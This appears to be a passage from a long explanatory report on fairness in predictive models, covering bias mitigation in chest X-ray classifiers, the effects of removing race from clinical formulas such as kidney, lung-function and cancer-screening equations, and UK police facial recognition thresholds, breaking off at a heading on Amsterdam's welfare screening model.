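Researchers trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from Boston. The baseline's miss rates for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several mitigation methods closed gaps like this on new images from the same source, with little change in AUROC. One was adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail.

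Other measures got worse. Among the networks trained to identify disease-free X-rays, those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem predicts this conflict when base rates differ. The fairer networks also had lower average precision and F1 scores. Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equalised odds often leads to levelling down. In 2022, Haoran Zhang and colleagues had found that chest X-ray classifiers achieved group fairness by becoming worse for every group.

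Bias can also enter before the diagnosis. Hospitals increasingly use AI reconstruction models to turn noisy scans, such as low-dose X-rays, into clearer images. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, passed such images to diagnostic models and found almost no change in overall accuracy. Differences in error rates between men and women grew by a median of 24%, though they started at only about 5 percentage points in the classification tasks. The researchers tried two ways of correcting the reconstruction models, but neither had much effect.

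### Moving to another hospital

Yang and colleagues then tested their Boston models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and group, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive in three. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, and −0.50 for a collapsed lung with patients grouped by sex and race. In the collapsed lung case, the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

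A model can lose its fairness when it is used on data from a new place, because the change can affect one group more than another. One network trained in California wrongly classified sick men and women as healthy at nearly equal rates. On images from Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A fairness constraint applied to the Californian data could not have corrected this, because that data showed almost no gap.

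Developers usually have to choose a model before they have data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and group. Picking the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps between groups elsewhere than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training gave the smallest average gap of the mitigation methods.

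This is compatible with the finding that removing group information creates new gaps when base rates differ, because a link between age and disease may hold in one hospital but be weaker in another, where a model that relies on it would make more mistakes. The results are averages, so adversarial training could still be a poor choice for a particular disease or hospital.

### Pneumonia and glaucoma

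Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, combined adversarial training with balanced sampling, which shows the network equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia. They tested the network on 1,000 X-rays from one public dataset, 250 from each of these four groups. AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.864, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.005 to 0.015, so the combined method may not have changed how well the network ranks X-rays overall.

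| | Women: before | Women: after | Men: before | Men: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia found, out of 250 cases | 200 | 201 | 205 | 215 |
| False alarms, out of 250 people without pneumonia | 73 | 69 | 55 | 63 |

Women had 18 more false alarms than men before the correction and 6 more afterwards. Two-thirds of that change came from extra false alarms in men. The network also found ten more cases of pneumonia in men but only one more in women, so the gap in detection grew.

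The sample is too small to be sure of either change. The estimated gap in false positive rates fell from 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 14.5) to 2.5 points (−5.4 to 9.9). The estimated gap in sensitivity rose from 2.0 points (−4.9 to 9.0) to 5.6 points (−0.6 to 12.2). Half the people in the test had pneumonia, a much larger share than most hospitals would see, so false alarms would make up more of the flagged cases in practice.

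Haupt and colleagues also used heat maps to estimate which parts of an X-ray influenced the uncorrected network. In women, 60.8% of the highlighted signal lay inside the lungs, compared with 64.7% in men. This share was lowest, at 42.0%, for false alarms in women. The network may have responded to breast tissue or other features outside the lungs, but the researchers did not test this, and such heat maps are imprecise.

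Many methods correct for only one characteristic at a time. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) addressed age, race and sex together in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*. In each small batch of training images, their method finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It then adds a penalty if sick patients in the low-scoring group rank below healthy patients from any group, or if healthy patients in the high-scoring group rank above sick ones.

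They tested the method on 3,300 retinal scans for glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays. They measured disparity by dividing the lowest group's true positive rate by the highest group's, doing the same for false positive rates, and subtracting the average of the two ratios from 1. Disparity fell from 0.354 to 0.226 for the retinal scans and from 0.254 to 0.127 for the X-rays, lower than with any of the five other methods they tried.

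AUROC fell by 0.006 for the retinal scans and 0.007 for the X-rays, while two of the other methods lost 0.061 on the retinal scans. Kurian and colleagues give standard errors over six training runs instead of confidence intervals. The standard errors imply rough 95% intervals from a loss of 0.014 to a gain of 0.002 for the retinal scans, and from a loss of 0.020 to a gain of 0.006 for the X-rays. These intervals reflect only variation between training runs, so the uncertainty for new patients is larger.

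The results are ratios, so they don't show whether any group's error rates got worse. The X-rays came from Beth Israel, which also supplied the larger set of emergency records and the images for Yang and colleagues' Boston models. Much of the favourable evidence on AUROC therefore comes from one hospital, and Kurian and colleagues did not test their method at another.

### Changed explanations

Doctors may want to know why a model rates a patient as high-risk. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a prediction relative to the model's average. Researchers can rank features by the average size of these effects. In Wang and colleagues' uncorrected model, for example, race strongly influenced the predicted risk of dropout, raising it for Black patients and lowering it for white patients.

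Anderson and Visweswaran compared SHAP feature rankings before and after constrained training and found that making a model fairer across racial groups can significantly change the rankings, sometimes differently for different groups. Some change is expected because a model can reduce the gap by relying less on features that differ between groups. But a doctor who had learned to trust the original explanations might see different ones for the same patient's score after the correction.

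Their statistical test does not measure the size of the change well. It checks whether the old and new rankings are correlated, and the researchers treat a non-significant result as a sign that the ranking has changed. The infection data have only seven features, so even a correlation of 0.75 would not be significant. A new ranking also does not always mean that the model performs equally well for different reasons, because the corrected neural network in that dataset had almost stopped detecting infections.

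## Does removing race from a medical formula make it fairer?

Some formulas that doctors use to estimate disease risk or organ function include the patient's race. Removing race seems the simplest way to make a formula treat groups the same, and a growing number of hospitals and medical specialties are giving up formulas that use it, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The effects of removing race vary widely. Without it, one breast cancer model identifies far fewer of the Black women who develop advanced cancer, while lung-function equations classify many more Black patients as impaired.

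### Why race was in the formulas

Developers usually added race to a formula because their data showed average differences between racial groups. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and Black Americans had higher average levels of it. Researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, so the formula raised estimated kidney function by about 16% for Black patients (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*).

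A higher estimate makes a patient look healthier. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate falls to 20. The adjustment would have raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, delaying the start of that waiting time. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the adjustment delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

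Race adjustment of lung function is older. The spirometer, which measures how much air a person can breathe out, dates from the mid-19th century. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, used it to compare enslaved Black people with free white people and found that the enslaved group had about 20% lower lung function. He presented this as evidence that Black people were suited to slavery. In 1974, researchers reported a 13% difference between Black and white asbestos workers without properly accounting for living conditions. Manufacturers later built modified versions of that figure into spirometers around the world.

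Critics of these adjustments say that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for genes or for lifetime exposure to pollution and poverty. An adjustment can also make the effects of bad living conditions look like normal biology. Horsfall and colleagues describe how medical organisations began reviewing their formulas after the Covid-19 pandemic and the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Race had been removed from kidney and obstetric formulas by 2021. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations called on doctors and pharmacists to use race-free kidney estimates for medication decisions as well.

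Removing race from the kidney formula also has a drawback. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which a race-free equation underestimated kidney function more for Black patients than for white patients. An underestimate can get a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug.

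### What leaving out a predictor does

Suppose that, among people with identical recorded features, a share q belongs to group A and has a risk of a, while the rest belong to group B and have a risk of b. A well-fitted model that doesn't know anyone's group gives them all the average risk:

q × a + (1 − q) × b.

If 10% of these people are in A with a risk of 8%, and 90% are in B with a risk of 4%, everyone gets a score of 4.4%. Researchers often measure this kind of error with the expected/observed ratio, which divides the number of cases a model predicts by the number that occur. The ratio here is 0.55 in A and 1.10 in B, so the model underestimates risk in A and overestimates it in B. The error is larger in A, the smaller group, because the average is closer to B's risk.

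The error disappears if a and b are equal, which happens when the recorded features already account for the difference between the groups. AUROC can miss the problem because it measures only ranking.

### Cancer models without race

In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a model that helps doctors decide how often to screen a woman and whether to offer extra imaging. They used records of 931,186 American women and fitted the model with and without race and ethnicity. Among women screened every year, the version without race and ethnicity predicted 0.61 times as many advanced cancers as occurred in Black women (95% interval 0.53 to 0.70) and 1.28 times as many as occurred in Asian women (1.05 to 1.66). For white women, the largest group, the ratio was 1.08.

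Without race, the model's other features captured little of the difference in risk between Black women and women overall. About 0.044% of all yearly screenings preceded an advanced cancer, compared with 0.083% among Black women. The model's average prediction for Black women was 0.051%.

The share of advanced cancers that the model classed as intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5% in Black women and rose from 6.1% to 16.7% in Asian women. Overall AUROC fell from 0.682 to 0.677, so a developer who checked only this number would have seen almost no harm.

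Removing race also shifted false alarms between groups. The model with race classed 58.5% of all Black women as intermediate or high risk, and the model without it classed 24.1% that way. Nearly all of these women would never develop advanced cancer, so removing race would spare many of them extra scans. But both versions classed slightly under a fifth of all women as intermediate or high risk. Removing race mostly shifted those classifications from Black women to white and Asian women, who had lower rates of advanced cancer.

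The model with race had an expected/observed ratio of exactly 1.00 in every group. A model with a separate term for each group automatically produces this result on the data used to fit it, so the ratios would probably be further from 1.00 for new patients. This effect doesn't explain the large error in the model without race.

Lung cancer screening is more complicated because race affects two parts of the calculation. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer Screening Eligibility* (Landy, Gomez and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that estimates how many days of life a current or former smoker would gain from screening. A person qualifies if the estimated gain is at least 16.2 days. A higher risk of dying from lung cancer increases the gain, and a shorter life expectancy reduces it. Black people died from lung cancer at a 48% higher rate than white people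 with the same recorded features, and from all causes at a 22% higher rate.

When Landy and colleagues refitted both parts without race, the effects of other features hardly changed. The hazard ratio for the heaviest smokers, for instance, fell from 2.45 to 2.42. The refitted model predicted 0.72 times the observed lung cancer deaths among Black people, although the 95% interval reached 1.00. The number of people eligible for screening fell by 39% among Black people but rose by 108% among Hispanic people and 73% among Asian people.

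They also tried keeping race in the model but changing how it was used. For each person from a minority group, they calculated the benefit of screening twice, once with the person's own life expectancy and once with that of a white person with the same features, and used the higher figure. Eligibility among Black people rose by 13% compared with the original model, and nobody lost eligibility. This method deliberately overstates life expectancy for some Black patients, on the grounds that a health system shouldn't deny people screening because discrimination or poor access to care has shortened their lives.

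Another reason to keep race in a formula is that a feature may be less informative for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, studied colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States. White participants who reported a family history of the disease had 1.74 times the odds of developing it within ten years compared with those who reported none. Among Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98, so reported family history did not predict the disease.

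Inheritance is unlikely to work so differently in the two groups. Black participants were more likely to say they didn't know their family history and less likely to report a case in the family, even though they had a higher cancer rate. A "no" for family history in their records is therefore less reassuring. A model that leaves out race has to weight the same answer equally for everyone.

When the model included race and let the effect of family history differ by race, the Black share of the higher-risk half of participants rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Black participants had about 72% of the cancers. AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.057). Better handling of family history doesn't fully explain the shift, because the adjusted model also gave Black participants higher odds of cancer in general. Zink and colleagues say those higher odds probably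 also reflect differences in screening, access to care and environment.

### A less clear case

Khor and colleagues predicted whether colorectal cancer would return within three years of surgery for 4,230 patients in California. Leaving out race made the predictions for Black patients less well calibrated and caused the model to miss a larger share of recurrences in every minority group. The table gives results at a risk threshold of 5%, above which patients would get closer follow-up. Net benefit is the value of the cases found minus the harm of false alarms, as a percentage of the best possible result.

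| | Missed recurrences: without race | With race | False positive rate: without race | With race | Net benefit: without race | With race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% | 65.7% | 67.5% |
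| All patients | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% | 65.4% | 64.6% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minority patients, but their figures only partly support this. About 76 of the Black patients had a recurrence, so when including race cut the share of missed recurrences from 8.3% to 7.0%, it caught roughly one more person. Including race also led to unnecessary follow-up for many more Black patients and lowered the model's net benefit for them. Asian patients gained most from including race, with about five fewer missed recurrences, while White patients had about ten more.

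For Hispanic patients, following up everyone would have had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than using either model. With so few recurrences, these differences could easily change in another sample. AUROC was 0.75 whether or not the model included race.

### Predicting what doctors did

Unlike the cancer models, some models predict a decision rather than a disease. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) used 376,211 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They trained two neural networks to predict whether the hospital admitted each patient, and gave only one of them the patient's race.

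The network's accuracy was 0.7675 both with and without race. But adding race lowered sensitivity from 0.535 to 0.432 for Black patients and from 0.489 to 0.389 for Hispanic patients, while raising it slightly for white patients, from 0.647 to 0.654. False alarms fell in the groups that lost sensitivity. Among 25,073 test visits by Black patients, the network with race missed about 735 more admissions but raised about 775 fewer false alarms, so accuracy hardly changed.

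The omitted-predictor effect works in the opposite direction here. The hospital had admitted Black patients in 28.6% of their visits and white patients in 43.4%, and the network that used race reproduced that difference more closely than the one that didn't. Matching the recorded difference meant recommending fewer Black patients for admission, whereas in the cancer studies it meant finding more illness in Black women.

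Whether that is harmful depends on why the admission rates differed. The label can't show why, because it records whether patients were admitted, not whether they needed to be. Lett and colleagues' models of admissions at the same hospital have the same limitation.

Licoppe and colleagues recommend that developers leave race out of clinical prediction models unless they have first evaluated its effect. The advice is sensible, but their result is weak evidence against using race in a model that predicts cancer. The result also depends on the threshold used to predict admission. Adding race lowered Black patients' predicted chance of admission by about 3 percentage points on average, and a lower threshold would catch some of the missed admissions but cause more false alarms.

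### Who has normal lungs?

A lung-function equation estimates how much air a healthy person of a given age, sex and height should be able to breathe out, and doctors compare a patient's result with that figure. The two main measurements are forced vital capacity (FVC), the total amount a person can force out after a deep breath, and FEV1, the amount forced out in the first second. Doctors usually consider a result abnormal if it is lower than that of 95% of healthy people.

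In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published separate equations for several racial and ethnic groups. Its newer equation, GLI Global, averages across the groups. In April 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended GLI Global for all patients.

The choice of reference equation has a large effect on how many Black people are classed as having impaired lung function. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* applied different 2012 equations to the same Americans. For Black people, the average expected FEV1 was 3.0 litres by the Black equation and 3.5 litres by the white one. An FEV1 of 2.4 litres would therefore be 80% of the average expected value by the Black equation and 69% by the white one. The share of Black people with an impaired FEV1 was 9.3% by the Black equation, 21.3% by an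 equation for other and mixed groups, and 36.9% by the white equation.

In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, Russell, Han and colleagues (2026) recalculated the results of 7,877 patients tested at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, about nine in ten of whom were Black. The share of Black patients with abnormal forced vital capacity (FVC) results went from lower than that of white patients to much higher.

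| | Abnormal FEV1: race-specific | GLI Global | Abnormal FVC: race-specific | GLI Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 37.4% | 52.1% | 32.4% | 48.4% |
| White | 48.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 26.1% |
| Hispanic | 29.0% | 20.7% | 26.1% | 18.2% |

The share of Black patients with a restrictive pattern, in which the lungs hold too little air, rose from 6.1% to 36.6%, mainly because of a change in how the hospital assessed total lung capacity rather than the switch to race-neutral spirometry. Doctors use total lung capacity to identify restriction. The hospital's old method for that measurement used an equation from 1964 for men and a 12% correction for Black patients, while the new method is based on data from white people only. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023) found that switching the spirometry equations increased the number of Black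 patients classed as having restriction by nearly 40%, much less than the sixfold rise at the hospital.

### Are the newly abnormal patients ill?

In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyzed repeated lung function tests from 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Switching to the race-neutral equation, GLI Global, changed at least one measurement from normal to abnormal for 19.2% of Black patients, and from abnormal to normal for 15.0% of white patients. If the new labels are right, lung function should decline faster in the newly abnormal patients than in patients who are normal by both equations.

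FEV1 fell by 2.06% a year in the newly abnormal Black patients, 1.59% in those who were normal by both equations and 1.89% in those who were abnormal by both. In white patients, it fell by 1.82% a year in the newly normal, close to the 1.97% in those who were normal by both. Accurate reclassification would produce this pattern, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 110 Black patients had a newly abnormal FEV1, and FVC showed no such pattern. Vyas and colleagues overstate this evidence when they say that the newly abnormal patients had accelerated decline.

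*Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea and Quantitative Chest CT Phenotypes* compared how well race-specific and race-neutral equations matched symptoms and chest scans in two groups of people with a history of smoking. It found no advantage for the race-specific equations. The race-neutral equations may have matched breathlessness slightly better, and they moved up to 19.0% of the Black participants into a more severe disease class.

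Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues (2025), in *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, studied the records of more than 9,000 patients in California and reached the opposite conclusion. Including race improved the fit of equations for normal lung function. They report that without race, 45% of Black patients classed as having blocked airways didn't have them, and the equation missed 27% of those who did. But they used race-specific equations as the standard for deciding who was ill, so any disagreement counted as an error by the race-neutral equation, and the figures can't show which of the two is right.

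The better fit of race-specific equations is evidence that average lung function differs between groups, but it doesn't show whether the lower average is healthy. If many people in the Black reference group grew up with polluted air or poor nutrition, their equation treats the resulting damage as normal. Part of the difference may also come from body proportions, such as longer legs relative to the torso, in which case the race-neutral equation classifies some healthy people as impaired.

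### Surgery, jobs and disability payments

The same reclassification can help a person in one setting and harm them in another. Surgeons use lung function to judge whether a patient with lung cancer can survive having part of a lung removed. According to the medical news site ConsultantLive, researchers gave 225 surgeons descriptions of patients with different versions of the test results. When the results were adjusted for African American patients, 79.2% of surgeons recommended removing a lobe of the lung, compared with 52.8% when the results were race-neutral. The cases were hypothetical, so the experiment doesn't show whether patients would lose a chance of a cure or avoid an operation too dangerous for them.

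For disability claims, a worse lung test result usually means more money. Horsfall and colleagues cite an estimate that, if race were removed from the formula, eligibility for impairment-based payments would double among Black adults and fall by a quarter among white adults. Yearly disability payments to Black veterans could rise by about $1.1 billion, while those to white veterans could fall by about $0.5 billion. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function* reports that the next update to the American Medical Association's impairment guides, which most US states use for workers' compensation, will drop race. But more Black applicants could fail the lung tests for jobs such as firefighting, and some could pay more for life insurance.

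In *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, Wallbanks (2026) accepts that the old equations have a racist history but opposes parts of the change. Combining varied populations widens the range of normal results, and Wallbanks argues that doctors will miss early disease in white patients, whose results may look up to 15% better than before. The race-neutral equation also uses the same data as the 2012 equations, so it adds nobody from the populations they left out. Vyas and colleagues' results for white patients newly classified as normal are mildly reassuring about missed disease, but they do not address the missing populations.

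Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) agree in *Author Reply* that the change affects clinical decisions. They say that all reference equations have limitations, and that doctors should re-evaluate decisions based on fixed thresholds. If a surgeon won't operate on patients whose lung-function scores fall below a cut-off chosen for the old equations, changing the equations but not the cut-off changes who gets surgery, even though nobody's lungs have changed.

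Most American lung specialists seem to favour the new race-neutral equations. Of the 66 who answered a survey in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (2026), 64% preferred them and 9% preferred race-specific ones. However, *From Recommendation to Reality* (2026) describes a survey in which most clinicians backed the change but only half could correctly answer two questions about how it would affect results.

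### Does the target explain the disagreement?

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the formulas predict. If a formula predicts disease, researchers can compare predicted with observed cases and see whose risk it underestimates. If it predicts past decisions, matching them more closely may only reproduce the decision-makers' mistakes. A reference range can't be checked against outcomes until someone links it to symptoms, later decline or death.

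This explanation has exceptions. The colorectal recurrence model predicts a disease, yet leaving out race gave Black and white patients a higher net benefit at the chosen threshold. PREVENT, the American Heart Association's 2023 calculator, also predicts disease and leaves out race. It estimates the risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure from features such as blood pressure, cholesterol and kidney function, and doctors can add a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. If those features account for most of the difference between groups, removing race has little effect on accuracy. But leaving race out doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for every group.

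Developers have also removed race from the calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean. The original version predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women than for white women with the same medical features, which could discourage them from trying. Horsfall and colleagues say that race-neutral formulas in obstetrics have shown promise in improving fairness without losing accuracy. Success depends on staff decisions as well as physical factors, because staff choose when to stop a labour and operate. A lower success rate among Black women could therefore reflect how hospitals treated them.

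How doctors use an estimate matters as well as what it predicts. A US government review in 2024 concluded that the effects of removing race depend heavily on the clinical context. Horsfall and colleagues also describe guidance from a panel of 14 experts that distinguishes between using an estimate to inform a patient's own choice and using it to allocate a scarce resource. Accuracy is the main concern when a patient is deciding whether to have a biopsy, but even accurate estimates can lead to an unfair distribution of transplants.

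Race can also affect how regulators judge care providers. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, compares deaths at each dialysis centre with the number expected for its patients. In July 2025 the agency that runs Medicare stopped collecting some information on race and ethnicity. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations…* (2026) reports that removing race from the calculation could make thousands of centres appear better or worse even if their care stayed the same.

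Wallbanks warns of a similar loss of information if lung clinics stop recording race because the equation no longer needs it. Researchers could no longer compare results between groups. Kerlikowske and colleagues removed race from the model, and they could calculate the ratio of 0.61 for Black women only because the records still included it.

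## What happened when police and welfare agencies tried to reduce bias?

British police and the city of Amsterdam have each tried to reduce bias in a system that helps officials decide whom to investigate. In 2024, police chiefs raised the threshold for face searches and reversed the change a month later. In 2023, Amsterdam piloted a reweighted model for screening welfare applications and then abandoned it. Both attempts affected real decisions, unlike the medical studies, so they show how officials reacted to a corrected system.

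### How a police face search works

When police have a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, a trained operator can use software to compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. Police treat the results as leads, not evidence, and both the operator and an investigating officer should check them.

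The software scores each photograph for its similarity to the suspect's face and returns the highest-scoring ones as candidates. Police can set a threshold to leave out photographs with lower scores. Without a threshold, every search returns candidates, even if the suspect isn't in the database. A high threshold removes most of the wrong people, but it can also remove the right person, especially if the picture is blurred.

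The best evidence on how the threshold affects different groups comes from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the police software by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory searched about 180,000 photographs for 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The photographs showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

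In a face search, the true positive rate is the share of searches for someone who is in the database that return the right person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for someone who isn't in the database that return anyone.

| Threshold | True positive rate: all | Asian | Black | White | False positive rate: Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
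| 0.70 | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A single threshold produces different false positive rates because the software more often gives high scores to pairs of different people in some groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The difference between Black and white women is much too large to be chance, but the often-repeated ratio of almost 100 to 1 is very imprecise because 0.1% of the searches for white women is about one search.

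Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false matches but opened a gap in true positive rates, with the software missing 13% of Black volunteers who were in the database, 9% of white ones and 2% of Asian ones. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a better compromise. Compared with 0.80, it cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2% and lowered the overall true positive rate by only 1.6 percentage points. It also left Black and white volunteers with nearly equal true positive rates.

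The person harmed by a false match is usually a stranger in the database, who often belongs to the same group as the suspect. The laboratory estimated who these strangers would be if the people police searched for had the same ethnic and gender mix as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the top false candidates, although they account for 7% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. These estimates also assume that the database has equal numbers from each group, which the real one doesn't.

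### A threshold raised and lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold for facial recognition matches, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. In documents quoted by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the council acknowledged that the change had significantly reduced bias but complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

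The fall from 56% to 14% is in the share of searches that returned any candidate, right or wrong, so it doesn't show how many correct identifications police lost. Suppose the suspect is in the database in 15 of every 100 searches. At the lower threshold, the software finds all 15 and returns only strangers in 41 of the other searches, for a total of 56. At the higher threshold, it finds 14 of the 15 and returns no strangers, so police lose one correct match and 41 false leads. But if the right person had been among the candidates in all 56 searches, police would have lost at least 42 correct matches.

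In Scotland, only about 2% of searches produced a match, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. If other forces have similar results, most of the lost candidates were probably not the person police were looking for. However, the article attributes the low figure to poor custody photographs. Poor images also lower the scores of true matches, so a high threshold may lose more of them in practice than it did in the laboratory, where the pictures were clear.

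Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office has disclosed that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people who are in the database. In the laboratory's test, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and zero for white men. At 0.75, it was 38.5% for Black women and 1.6% for white men. The police database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike.

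The Home Office describes the bias as limited to certain circumstances and relies on human checks to prevent harm. Police have reissued their guidance on these checks. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of police facial recognition in London, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

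By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a false match. Parliament's science office, POST, has since linked retrospective facial recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

### A better algorithm, but not yet a solution

Police faced such a hard choice partly because their software was outdated. They were using a version from 2020, which its maker had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. As in the benchmark studies, a weak baseline can make the trade-off look larger than it needs to be.

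The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same volunteers. The lowest similarity score for two pictures of the same person was 3,981. The highest for two different people, excluding a pair of identical twins, was 3,051. Any threshold between these scores gave a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group. Perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the theorems on conflicting fairness criteria.

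This result may not hold for real searches. The volunteers' pictures were mostly clear, but police often search with blurred or partly hidden faces. The police database is also far larger than the test one. If true and false matches get overlapping scores, police will again have to choose which errors to accept. Group differences reappeared in the test when the laboratory moved the threshold far enough. At a threshold of 7,727, for instance, the software found 97.4% of Asian volunteers but 92.5% of Black ones.

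Police will also need to choose the new threshold using the new software, because each algorithm scores faces on its own scale. Essex Police planned to run live cameras at a threshold of 0.6 or above to equalise false positive rates. Biometric Update reported that campaigners had pointed out that this figure came from a test of another company's algorithm. The force later paused the cameras to work on the software and its procedures, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

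The Home Office expected to test the replacement in early 2026 and start using it that year. It is unclear whether police had begun using it by December. Meanwhile, attempts to modernise the Police National Database had ended because they failed to meet standards for time, cost and quality, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026).

Inspectors published the report that the Home Office had requested on 11 November 2026. They found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). They also found problems with the human checks. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on one without enough other evidence. In a small number of cases, this led to inappropriate action against people.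 Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces.

These findings weaken the Home Office's defence that trained officers catch the software's mistakes, but they don't show how often officers' checks fail, or whether they fail more often for some groups. Ben Russell, the police lead on facial recognition, welcomed the inspectors' acknowledgement of the technology's potential and said forces remained committed to using it proportionately.

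Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. That is higher than the 56% before the 2024 change, but it doesn't measure how many of the candidates were the right person. A week before the inspection report, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) set out plans for a specific law and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

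### Amsterdam's Smart Check

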